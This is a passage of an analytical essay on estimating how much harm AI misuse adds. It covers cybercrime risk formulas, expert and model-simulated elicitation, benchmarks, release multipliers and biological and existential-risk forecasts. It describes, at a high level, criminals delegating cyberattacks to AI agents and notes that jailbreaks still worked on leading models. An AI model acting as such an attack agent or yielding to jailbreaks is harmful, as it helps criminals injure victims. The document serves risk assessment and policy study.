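If agents raised the chance of exploiting a flaw to 37.5% but didn't change the chance of successful phishing, the combined chance would rise to 50%, as in the example. But the formula would overstate this chance if the same alert IT manager tended to block both routes.

The CHOICE rule applies when taking one route rules out the others. A thief might smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but trying both could expose the operation. The overall chance of success is the average of the routes' chances, weighted by how often attackers choose each. A gang that picked phishing half the time and software flaws the other half would get into 22.5% of clinics.

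Choosing the wrong rule can distort the result a lot. Anterola and colleagues point out that a biological attacker may have several ways to acquire materials, so a model that includes only one of them will understate the risk. The cyber models also assign no probability to routes nobody thought to include, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a more complete model would add a term for them.

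### Estimating the baseline

Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline from incident reports, police and industry statistics, case studies and expert review. Much of their data comes from a two- or three-year period before attackers had widely adopted AI. Anyone rebuilding the baseline now would have to use even older data or somehow remove AI's contribution from recent figures.

Success rates are especially hard to find because calculating them requires a count of failures. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims may not notice an attack that didn't work.

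Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review would catch bad estimates. They altered three of the twelve probabilities in one ransomware scenario and rewrote the explanations to match, then told the reviewer that some values might be false. In one case, they raised the chance of running malicious code on a victim's machines from 50% to 85%. The reviewer thought 85% was a little high and suggested 60%. In another, they cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, and he replied that this step was unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

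His comments on all three were closer to the original estimates than to the false ones. This is some evidence that a reviewer can catch large errors. But there was only one reviewer, he knew to look for false values, and his agreement with the original estimates doesn't show that they were accurate.

### From test scores to uplift

Analysts can't wait several years for crime statistics each time a company releases a model, so Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of how much a model could help an attacker. The tasks in a useful benchmark resemble the steps of the attack, and some are hard enough that even the best models fail them. If the best models passed every task, their scores wouldn't show which was more capable.

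The cyber report uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. Some of the report's scenarios involve phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the researchers have to assume that technical skill is a rough guide to that ability too.

Benchmarks can also go out of date quickly. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench because models were scoring about 93%. They chose AISI's 32-step simulated attack as their main indicator, but newer models have since solved a harder AISI range in every run they completed.

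A test result can also conflict with an estimate made by multiplying step probabilities. Anterola and colleagues multiplied probabilities taken mainly from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario and got a success rate of 0.084 for taking over a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview's results on the 32-step range implied a rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues call this sevenfold gap an open question.

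Converting a test score into a number of crimes relies on expert judgement, because no formula exists for it. Murray and colleagues rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that model. In the clinic example, an expert might put the chance of getting in at 0.42 for a model that can solve only the easiest task, 0.5 for one that can solve the middle task and 0.65 for one that can solve all five. After testing a real model, analysts can look up the estimate that matches its score.

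The experts work in two rounds. In the first, each expert works alone and writes down the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, their confidence that the truth lies within that range, and their reasons. They then discuss their disagreements in a session led by experienced forecasters and make a second set of estimates on their own, without having to agree. Giving a range before the discussion is meant to reduce overconfidence and stop the most forceful person from deciding the answer.

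Getting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For a single ransomware scenario with ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert made 50 sets of estimates and then revised them. The researchers used human experts to estimate uplift only in that scenario. For the other eight, they had a language model play five invented experts, an approach they describe as experimental.

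### Carrying uncertainty through to the total

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. In the cyber models, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to total harm. When an analyst enters a higher score, the software updates everything that depends on it. A network can also include a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, with arrows to several steps, although the published models leave this out for simplicity.

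The experts supply a range for each factor, so the researchers fit a curve to each range to show which values the expert considers more likely. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as attempts or dollars, they use a related curve called a PERT distribution. Its average is:

average = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

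If a gang most likely makes 30 attempts, but could make as few as 10 or as many as 110, the average is (10 + 4 × 30 + 110) ÷ 6, or 40. Using 30 instead would leave out a quarter of the expected attempts.

The software then combines the curves by Monte Carlo sampling. It picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's curves, calculates the total harm and records it. After thousands of repetitions, the recorded totals show how likely the expected annual harm is to exceed any given amount, according to the experts.

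Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps their estimates consistent. Suppose two experts agree that there will be 150 gangs and that each success will cost $1.2 million, but disagree about the rest:

| | Attempts per gang | Probability of success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 20 | 0.02 | $72 million |
| Alarmed expert | 60 | 0.04 | $432 million |
| Average of the two harm estimates | | | $252 million |
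| Harm calculated from the averaged factors | 40 | 0.03 | $216 million |

Averaging the factors first makes the estimate $36 million too low, because the expert who expects more attempts also expects more of them to succeed. It also hides the sixfold disagreement between the experts.

This range reflects how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much harm will vary from year to year. An average of $216 million a year could come from 180 attacks of similar size every year, or from one $21.6 billion disaster a century. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling these separately.

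### Which factor contributes most

Attempts per gang grew more than any other factor in the clinic example, but how much of the extra harm they account for depends on whether the other factors have already risen. If attempts quadruple and nothing else changes, annual harm rises by $60 million, from $20 million to $80 million. If the other factors have already risen, the same change raises it by $162 million, from $54 million to $216 million.

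Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's share of the uplift is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase:

| Factor | Increase | Natural logarithm | Share of the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1.5-fold | 0.405 | 17% |
| Attempts per actor | 4-fold | 1.386 | 58% |
| Probability of success | 1.5-fold | 0.405 | 17% |
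| Damage per success | 1.2-fold | 0.182 | 8% |
| Total | 10.8-fold | 2.380 | 100% |

The researchers derive these shares from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. With logarithms, every order gives the same answer. A factor that falls has a negative share, and they scale the shares so that their absolute values still add up to 100%.

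The shares explain growth, but they don't measure how much harm defenders could prevent. Holding attempts at the old level of 10 per gang would reduce harm from $216 million to $54 million, a 75% cut, even though attempts account for only 58% of the growth. Locking the records accounts for none of the growth because its success rate stays at 0.2, but if better backups at clinics halved that rate, total harm would also halve.

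### Where delegation enters

Delegation could raise all four factors. Agents that supply missing skills or replace accomplices increase the number of people who can attack. Agents that work unattended increase the number of attempts, which is probably their largest effect. The operator who ran Cairn against online shops tried more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks, whereas each gang in the example makes only 40 attempts a year, even with AI.

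"Attempts per actor" may become a less useful number as agents take over more of the work. Anterola and colleagues note that when agents run attacks at machine speed, the number of attempts may depend more on what the AI can do than on how many people use it. A few heavy users could then account for most of the attacks, so counting criminals would be of little use in estimating the risk.

The formula also assumes that the factors vary independently, which is unlikely if AI brings in beginners. Suppose the 100 experienced gangs make 55 attempts each and succeed 4% of the time, while the 50 newcomers make 10 attempts each and succeed 1% of the time. The average gang still makes 40 attempts and has a 3% success rate, as in the example. But the total is now 225 successes instead of 180, and the harm is $270 million instead of $216 million, because the more skilled gangs also make more attempts.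 Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their models, which don't account for the possibility that a higher chance of success attracts more attackers.

An agent can retry a failed step in the chain. If a step works 20% of the time, five independent tries give a 67% chance of at least one success. Five tries by the same model are unlikely to be independent, though, because the model may keep making the same mistake. Analysts also have to avoid counting retries twice, once as extra attempts and again as a higher chance of success.

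Mass campaigns raise a similar problem. A gang that emails 1,000 clinics has made either one attempt or 1,000, depending on the definition, and the probability of success has to be based on the same definition. Murray and colleagues, in their model of criminals who steal and sell login details, count each attack on an individual target as one attempt and assume that the preparation for the whole campaign always succeeds.

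Delegating work to an agent has a less predictable effect on damage. An agent could search stolen files for whatever would most embarrass a clinic, which might increase the ransom. But if the agent lost the key needed to decrypt the clinic's records, the mistake would hurt the clinic without helping the gang. The formula measures victims' losses, not criminals' profits, so a gang can cause the full damage in the model even if it struggles to launder its money.

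Analysts also can't scale the estimates up without limit, because gangs run out of good targets and clinics improve their defences. The published models don't describe in detail how defenders would respond.

### How a model's release changes the harm

The estimates in the cyber report assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues considered adding a factor for the chance of getting such access but left it out, because jailbreaks still worked on the leading models.

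Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier that depends on how a developer releases a model. They set it at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, and apply it to the harm that AI adds:

extra harm under a given form of release = release multiplier × extra harm with public access

If the $196 million of extra harm to clinics assumes public access, the multipliers give the following results. Where a multiplier varies by type of attacker, the last column uses the value for ransomware gangs that target small businesses.

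| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Extra annual harm to clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it (an open-weight model) | 2 | $392 million |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $196 million |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | about $114 million |
| Approved customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | about $1 million |
| The developer's own staff only | about 0 | about $0 |

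The baseline harm of $20 million stays the same in every row because it comes from attacks that don't depend on AI. Open weights get a multiplier above 1 because users can alter the model and build it into their own automated tools. Restricting access to approved customers works best against unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks. A state can set up a front company or steal a customer's account, so its multiplier is 90 times as high as an amateur's.

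Each multiplier combines five quantities:

multiplier = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Access reflects how easily attackers can get in, capability reflects how much of the model's ability remains available to them, and throughput reflects how heavily they can use it. Detection failure is how often they escape notice, and leakage covers other routes, such as theft of the model. With invented values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for the first four factors, their product is 0.09, and adding 0.01 for leakage gives a multiplier of 0.1.

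Analysts can also work backwards from a limit on harm. If a regulator will accept at most $10 million of extra harm to clinics, the highest acceptable multiplier is 10 ÷ 196, or about 0.05. The developer would have to show that its safeguards remove about 95% of the exposure that public access would create.

The equation shows what a developer would need to measure, but Anterola and colleagues assumed the values of its multipliers. They describe these values as targets for auditors to check, not as measurements of how well any company's safeguards work. They also give single figures rather than the Monte Carlo ranges that Murray and colleagues recommend.

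A developer deciding whether to release a new model faces another difficulty, because the baseline is a world without useful AI. The developer needs to compare releasing the model with withholding it in a world where gangs already have other models. If gangs can download one that is nearly as good, restricting the new model will prevent much less harm than its multiplier implies.

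## What have the quantitative models found, and how far can they be trusted?

According to Murray and colleagues, the AI systems of late 2025 would increase expected harm in seven of nine kinds of cyberattack. Anterola and colleagues calculate that giving the public access to one powerful model would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Both groups warn against relying on their exact figures. Most estimates for biological attacks are forecasts by panels of experts, because the evidence is too limited for a similar calculation.

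### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first matched the best scores they could find in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and an OpenAI coding agent had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

| Attack | Attacker | Expected harm with late-2025 AI |
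|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a company's invoice payments through phishing | Amateur | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Stealing data with bought passwords, then extorting the victim | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Stealing login details to sell | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Gang of about ten | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | Gang of about ten | Higher |
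| Ransomware against a large company | Gang of about ten | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power utility | State-level hackers | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major power utility | State-level hackers | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | A leading state's top cyber unit | Lower |

Estimated harm was considerably higher still with the hypothetical system. Phishing ranked highest at the 2025 level because language models could already research targets and write emails tailored to them. Otherwise the results followed no clear pattern, and AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts.

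None of the four factors (attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage) dominated across all scenarios. A factor that explained most of the increase in one scenario could be unimportant or even fall in another. However, attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

The results from the paired scenarios were mixed on whether AI would help attackers move on to bigger targets. More gangs attacked small companies, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The number of attackers grew more at large power utilities than at small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

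The two decreases in the table are probably due in part to how the estimates were made. The estimators argued that AI tools could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the earlier example, a gang's attempts were most likely 30 but could range from 10 to 110, for an average of 40. An estimator who expects no change and writes "20 to 40, most likely 30" has cut the average by a quarter. If the averages for all four factors fell by a quarter in this way, expected harm would fall by about two-thirds, even though no estimator had predicted less crime.

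### Human and simulated experts

Those estimators were the five invented experts, all simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model also made estimates for ransomware against small companies, the one scenario the nine human experts covered, so Murray and colleagues could compare the two groups on that scenario.

The groups largely agreed about probabilities. For each step of the attack, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities, so halving three of them would reduce total harm to one-eighth. The human experts' estimate of the total increase was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

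The human experts' estimates may also be wrong. One expert estimated an AI-assisted factor at only a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. The human average also depended heavily on a few very high values, and more than three-quarters of the possible totals fell below it.

The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable system, even though the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because one model played all five and they are likely to share its errors.

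Murray and colleagues defend the experiment on practical grounds, because their nine scenarios need thousands of estimates and a human panel takes weeks or months to cover one scenario. A cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated values for implausible ones. They argue that simulated experts would be useful even if they only matched human forecasters, because they are much faster and cheaper. So far, the simulated experts have nearly matched the human forecasters on the probabilities in one scenario, which gives little reassurance about the quantities in the other eight.

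### Do agents matter mainly because they make more attempts?

In the models, the number of attempts per attacker is never the factor that contributes most, even though an agent can attack websites all night for a few dollars per site. If this is correct, delegating attacks to agents does more harm in other ways, for example by bringing in new attackers or making attacks more likely to succeed.

The simulated experts expected only a modest increase in attempts, mainly because attackers who strike more often need more servers and other infrastructure and are more likely to attract the police. For small-company ransomware, they added that people would still have to check the AI's work. Some human experts expected many more attacks because AI could take over the slowest work, which is finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. Others doubted that gangs would want the attention.

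The finding concerns only attempts *per attacker*. Total volume also rises when more people attack, and it generally rose in the models, most of all for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. Volume could therefore matter a great deal even if each attacker made only a few more attempts.

It also rests on the kind of estimate that the simulated experts seem to get wrong. Suppose they predict that attempts will double and the success rate will triple, which makes the success rate the larger contributor. If their figure for attempts is 70% too low, attempts will rise nearly sevenfold and contribute more. But estimates of the number of attackers and the damage per attack may also be too low, so correcting them all wouldn't necessarily put attempts first.

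The October 2026 evidence undermines the point about infrastructure. The Cairn operator launched more than 1,000 projects in about three weeks using roughly $5,000 worth of AI, and fear of detection doesn't seem to have limited the operator either. But a gang that contacts its victims to demand a ransom may have more reason to be cautious than someone quietly collecting access to online shops.

One busy operator's case can't show which factor matters most across cybercrime. Nobody knows how many sites this person would have attacked without agents, and hackers were scanning websites automatically long before agents existed. In the Unit 42 case from November, the operator ran only 25 operations in two months but got into or took data from 10 organisations, so agents may have raised the success rate more than the number of attacks. The reasons the simulated experts gave now look weak as general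 limits on what agents can do, but it remains unproven that delegation helps attackers mainly by increasing volume.

### The $68 billion illustration

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through its developer's servers.

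For phishing and account theft, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and $10,000 of harm per success. AI adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of the added attempts succeed:

80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

| Kind of attack | Extra annual harm |
|---|---|
| Phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small companies | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $18.00 billion |
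| Attacks by elite groups and states | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $67.90 billion |

Only the middle row uses a measurement of what the model can do. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anterola and colleagues give the added attacks on large companies a 60% chance of success. By their method, a model that never completed the simulation would still add $49.9 billion, nearly three-quarters of the headline figure. That amount comes from the assumption that AI adds 10 to 20% more low-skill attacks and makes those extra attacks more successful.

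This calculation can't settle the argument about volume, because its makers assumed the growth in attempts. They consider their volume figures conservative, since agents working at machine speed could increase attempts by far more than 20%. The calculation also assumes that existing attackers get no benefit from AI. If the original 80 million phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time instead of the assumed 10%, that alone would add another $16 billion.

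The model also assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI, which raises the estimate. Anterola and colleagues tested this assumption and found that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if better defences halved the added harm from low-skill attacks, and to $18.25 billion if they eliminated that added harm.

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the amount of property damage that California's law on advanced AI treats as catastrophic. To bring the added harm below that level, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that public access creates. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while most of their total comes from many small crimes.

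Their main conclusion is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm even if cybercrime initially costs only $100 billion. In that case, the extra harm would be $13.6 billion. This test changes the starting total but not the assumed increases, so someone who thinks AI adds hardly any low-skill attacks has no reason to accept the result.

### Why biological attacks don't yet have a comparable number

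Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and decided that the evidence was too thin to set a quantitative threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of casualties are all hypothetical. There are no outcomes to check a model against, whereas estimates about cybercrime can be compared with breach reports and police statistics.

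The available tests also give mixed results. Leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virus experiments, while experts score about 22%. Models seem to help much less with a whole project. In Anthropic's trials, people working with Claude Opus 4 wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, but Anthropic judged its successor, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. These trials were small and had no published margins of error, so the differences between models may be due to chance. An earlier RAND experiment by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model.

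Anterola and colleagues sketch a threshold for later use, which might apply when experts estimate that a model doubles an attacker's overall chance of success, provided the gain comes from the hardest stages, such as getting materials and preparing and releasing the agent. Nobody has yet published the stage-by-stage estimates this would require.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Forecasters can skip the stages and estimate the final outcome directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change it.

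In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey built around the Cambridge laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly help novices complete the core tasks. They asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage.

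| Survey | Condition | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey (experts only) | None | 0.3% |
| | AI matches a top team of virologists on the virology test | 1.5% |
| | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| | The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
| Later survey (all groups) | Before learning the trial's results | 0.3% |
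| | After learning them | 0.2% |
| | A future trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

In the later survey, "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, so even a perfect forecast would overstate the risk from misuse. The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed a lot afterwards, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group.

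Most forecasters in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Based on the experts' conditional forecast, the risk would by then have been about 1.5%. Yet the second panel, surveyed later, gave a median of 0.3%. This suggests that people may find a test score less alarming once a model has achieved it than they expected to beforehand, although the two panels were different and answered different questions.

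In the trial, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks. The median virologist had expected 40% and the median superforecaster 16%. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, so the gap could be partly luck, but it is still a reason for caution about any model whose estimates of uplift come mainly from specialists.

Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030.

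### Outdated tests, missing failures and overlapping attacks

The best AI systems had nearly mastered Cybench by July 2026, so they were close to the hypothetical system in the cyber models on one of its two benchmarks. Analysts can replace a benchmark, as Anterola and colleagues did, but they must then ask experts how each new score would affect each factor.

A benchmark can measure a system's ability poorly even when it is still difficult. Murray and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. An OpenAI agent had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Under their scoring rule, this counted as being able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. They acknowledge that this conversion is imperfect and that newer models, whose results had not been published, might have scored better.

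The shortage of data on failed attacks may be easier to fix. For now, Murray and colleagues deal with it by asking for wide ranges and having experts review the estimates. But agents often log everything they try, so researchers who find those logs can count failures as well as successes. Even if attackers who leave logs exposed aren't typical, success rates from these logs would be better than guesses based on successes alone.

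Defenders are harder to include because their response depends on what attackers do. Murray and colleagues left out new defences, arguing that attackers usually adopt technology faster. That is more plausible over a few months than over several years, when companies have time to replace old software and change how they work.

Crimes can also enable other crimes. A thief may sell stolen passwords to a ransomware gang, so a model that treats the theft and the ransomware as separate can count the same harm twice. The steps within one attack are linked too. Murray and colleagues argue that tying every estimate to the same AI test score captures some of this dependence, and they suggest joining their separate models. Anterola and colleagues neglect these links in their cyber calculation and recommend a fuller diagram of how attacks depend on one another.

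The best general defence of these models is that their predictions can be checked against what happens. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing happens, analysts will know to revise it. A vague warning of "significant" uplift is much harder to disprove. But the $67.9 billion estimate is less than 14% of the assumed $500 billion baseline, which could itself be wrong by hundreds of billions, so nobody could tell from the total whether extra harm on that scale had occurred.

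### When the average hides the worst case

The worst attack in the $67.9 billion calculation is a national-scale compromise of systems, costing $10 billion each time it succeeds. Anterola and colleagues assume that there would be 12 attempts a year without AI, that AI adds 2% more, and that one in 1,000 of these extra attempts succeeds. The extra harm therefore averages only $2.4 million a year. If the true success rate were 100 times higher, the extra harm would average $240 million, still less than 0.4% of the total, so even a large error in this estimate would barely change it.

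Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of harm exceeding a given amount. The epidemic forecasts give roughly that, but they group together all epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. A 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic means 300 expected deaths a year if the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, and 300,000 if it would kill 100 million. Neither survey's headline forecast separates these cases or gives the chance of an epidemic from which humanity would not recover.

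## Could scaled misuse cause an existential catastrophe?

Arguments about AI misuse, like the epidemic forecasts, often group disasters that humanity could recover from with ones that it couldn't. The cyberattacks of 2026 already support the claim that agents will help malicious people do more harm. Claiming that misuse could cause a global catastrophe goes much further, and claiming that it could cause an existential one goes further still.

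In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) deliberately uses "xrisk" for both of the larger claims, because a catastrophe might set off wars or a breakdown of infrastructure that eventually led to extinction. But the step from catastrophe to extinction needs its own argument. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND consider AI-enabled bioweapons potentially catastrophic but manageable. A reader could agree with them and still doubt that such weapons threaten humanity's whole future.

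### Easy destruction and many actors

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a general case that widespread access to dangerous technology could end in disaster. He considers it lucky that a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could have banned physics research or confiscated glass, but the secret would have leaked or someone else would have rediscovered it. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of revenge or curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

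Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems that require countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

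The argument depends on a large number of people being able to make a weapon of mass destruction. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon if they could. If 1,000 people can make one, there is only a 0.1% chance that any of them is willing to use it. If ten million people can, we should expect about ten to be willing, and the chance that none is willing is about one in 22,000. A first attack could also inspire others.

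This calculation assumes that willing people are as likely as anyone else to have the ability, but at present they may be less likely. Nielsen observes that people who want to bring about an apocalypse are often seriously mentally ill and not especially competent, and he worries that AI could supply the competence they lack. An agent would supply that competence if it replaced years of training or a team of colleagues.

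The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to build and still threaten civilisation. In one of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people can build one small nuclear device in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. In another, the same team can, in the same time, make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

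Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold below existential catastrophe because he wanted to know what would justify drastic changes to policing and world government, and a disaster on this scale would be enough. He defines a separate version of the vulnerable world hypothesis for existential risk, but it isn't the main subject of his paper. He leaves open whether even the weaker version is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

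Bostrom was writing about technology in general, but Nielsen applies the argument to AI systems that outperform people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. He fears that such systems could quickly find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill more than 90% of humanity and that people might otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never discovered. He mentions mirror bacteria as one candidate. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise them. The agents of 2026 are well short of the systems he describes.

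### What more attempts do to the odds

If each attempt has the same independent probability *p* of causing an existential catastrophe, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts does so is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expression in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail. If *p* is one in a million, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.01% for 100 attempts and about 9.5% for 100,000.

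Nobody knows *p*, and it may be zero. The right-hand column below assumes a 10% chance that each attempt has a one-in-100,000 probability of success and a 90% chance that no attempt can succeed. The average probability per attempt is still one in a million.

| Number of attempts | Risk if *p* is one in a million | Risk if *p* is probably zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
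| 1,000,000 | 63% | 10% |

The 6.3% comes from 0.10 × (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰). The risk in this column can never exceed 10%, however many people try, because there is a 90% chance that they are all attempting something impossible. If 100,000 attempts had failed, the chance that such attempts can succeed at all would fall from 10% to about 4%.

When *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. If scam messages and break-ins at online shops can't end civilisation, alone or together, then more of them won't either. An estimate of existential risk should therefore count only attempts that could cause an existential catastrophe, and agents can't multiply those nearly as easily. An attempt to build a biological weapon still needs materials, a laboratory and weeks of physical work, so 100,000 serious attempts would be an extraordinary number.

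The risk in any one year also depends on how the attempts are spread over time. If all 100,000 happen in one year, that year's risk is 9.5%. If they happen over 1,000 years, the risk is about 0.01% a year, and a measure that stopped every attempt for a decade would reduce the total risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk often use the total risk over a long future when they should use the risk in a particular period.

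The rule that *p* must be above zero has one important exception, because civilisation may survive any single attack but not many together. In Bostrom's example of easy nuclear bombs, no single attacker could devastate civilisation, but hundreds of attackers could each destroy a city. The number of attacks can therefore matter either by giving more chances for one to be existential or by letting the damage from many smaller ones add up.

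### Motive, skill and the record of large plots

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at one in 30. Part of his argument, similar to Bostrom's, is that as more people gain access to a biological technique, the chance grows that one of them is malicious. In a post from his series *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) reviews Ord's evidence and finds little support for so high a number.

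Much of the evidence concerns disasters that humanity would survive. Ord concludes from past laboratory escapes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for work on pathogens that could match the 1918 flu. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks a pandemic of that size has a one-in-30 chance of ending civilisation for good. He also cites a thousand-page study, commissioned by the US government, of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Its largest modelled casualty figure was 80 million, about 1% of humanity.

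Thorstad makes a similar point about Ord's argument from wider access. Even if more people will be able to alter a virus, and some of them will want to kill everyone, Ord still has to show that the technique will give them a way to do it. In terms of the formula, he has given reasons to expect *n* to rise, but few reasons to think *p* is above zero.

The history of biological weapons gives some support to this scepticism. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Yet an expert whom Thorstad quotes concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. If a superpower struggled, a small group with an AI adviser would presumably struggle too. But the Soviet Union mostly wanted weapons an army could use, and someone who doesn't care where a disease spreads has fewer requirements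 to meet.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s, is the usual example of a group with apocalyptic aims. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, but its attempt to weaponise anthrax failed. Nielsen cites a historian's claim that police found enough sarin to kill over four million people, while according to Ord the cult's attacks killed 22. Much of that difference is presumably because getting a poison to its victims is hard, even for a group that knows how to make it.

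People disagree about what the cult wanted. Ord writes that it sought the destruction of humanity, and Thorstad says this is false. Nielsen writes that its top leaders turned from predicting an apocalypse to trying to start one, but that members expected to be among the few saved. On that account, the cult wanted an enormous number of deaths but not extinction. A group like this might avoid a weapon that threatened its own members, although it could misjudge how far the weapon would spread.

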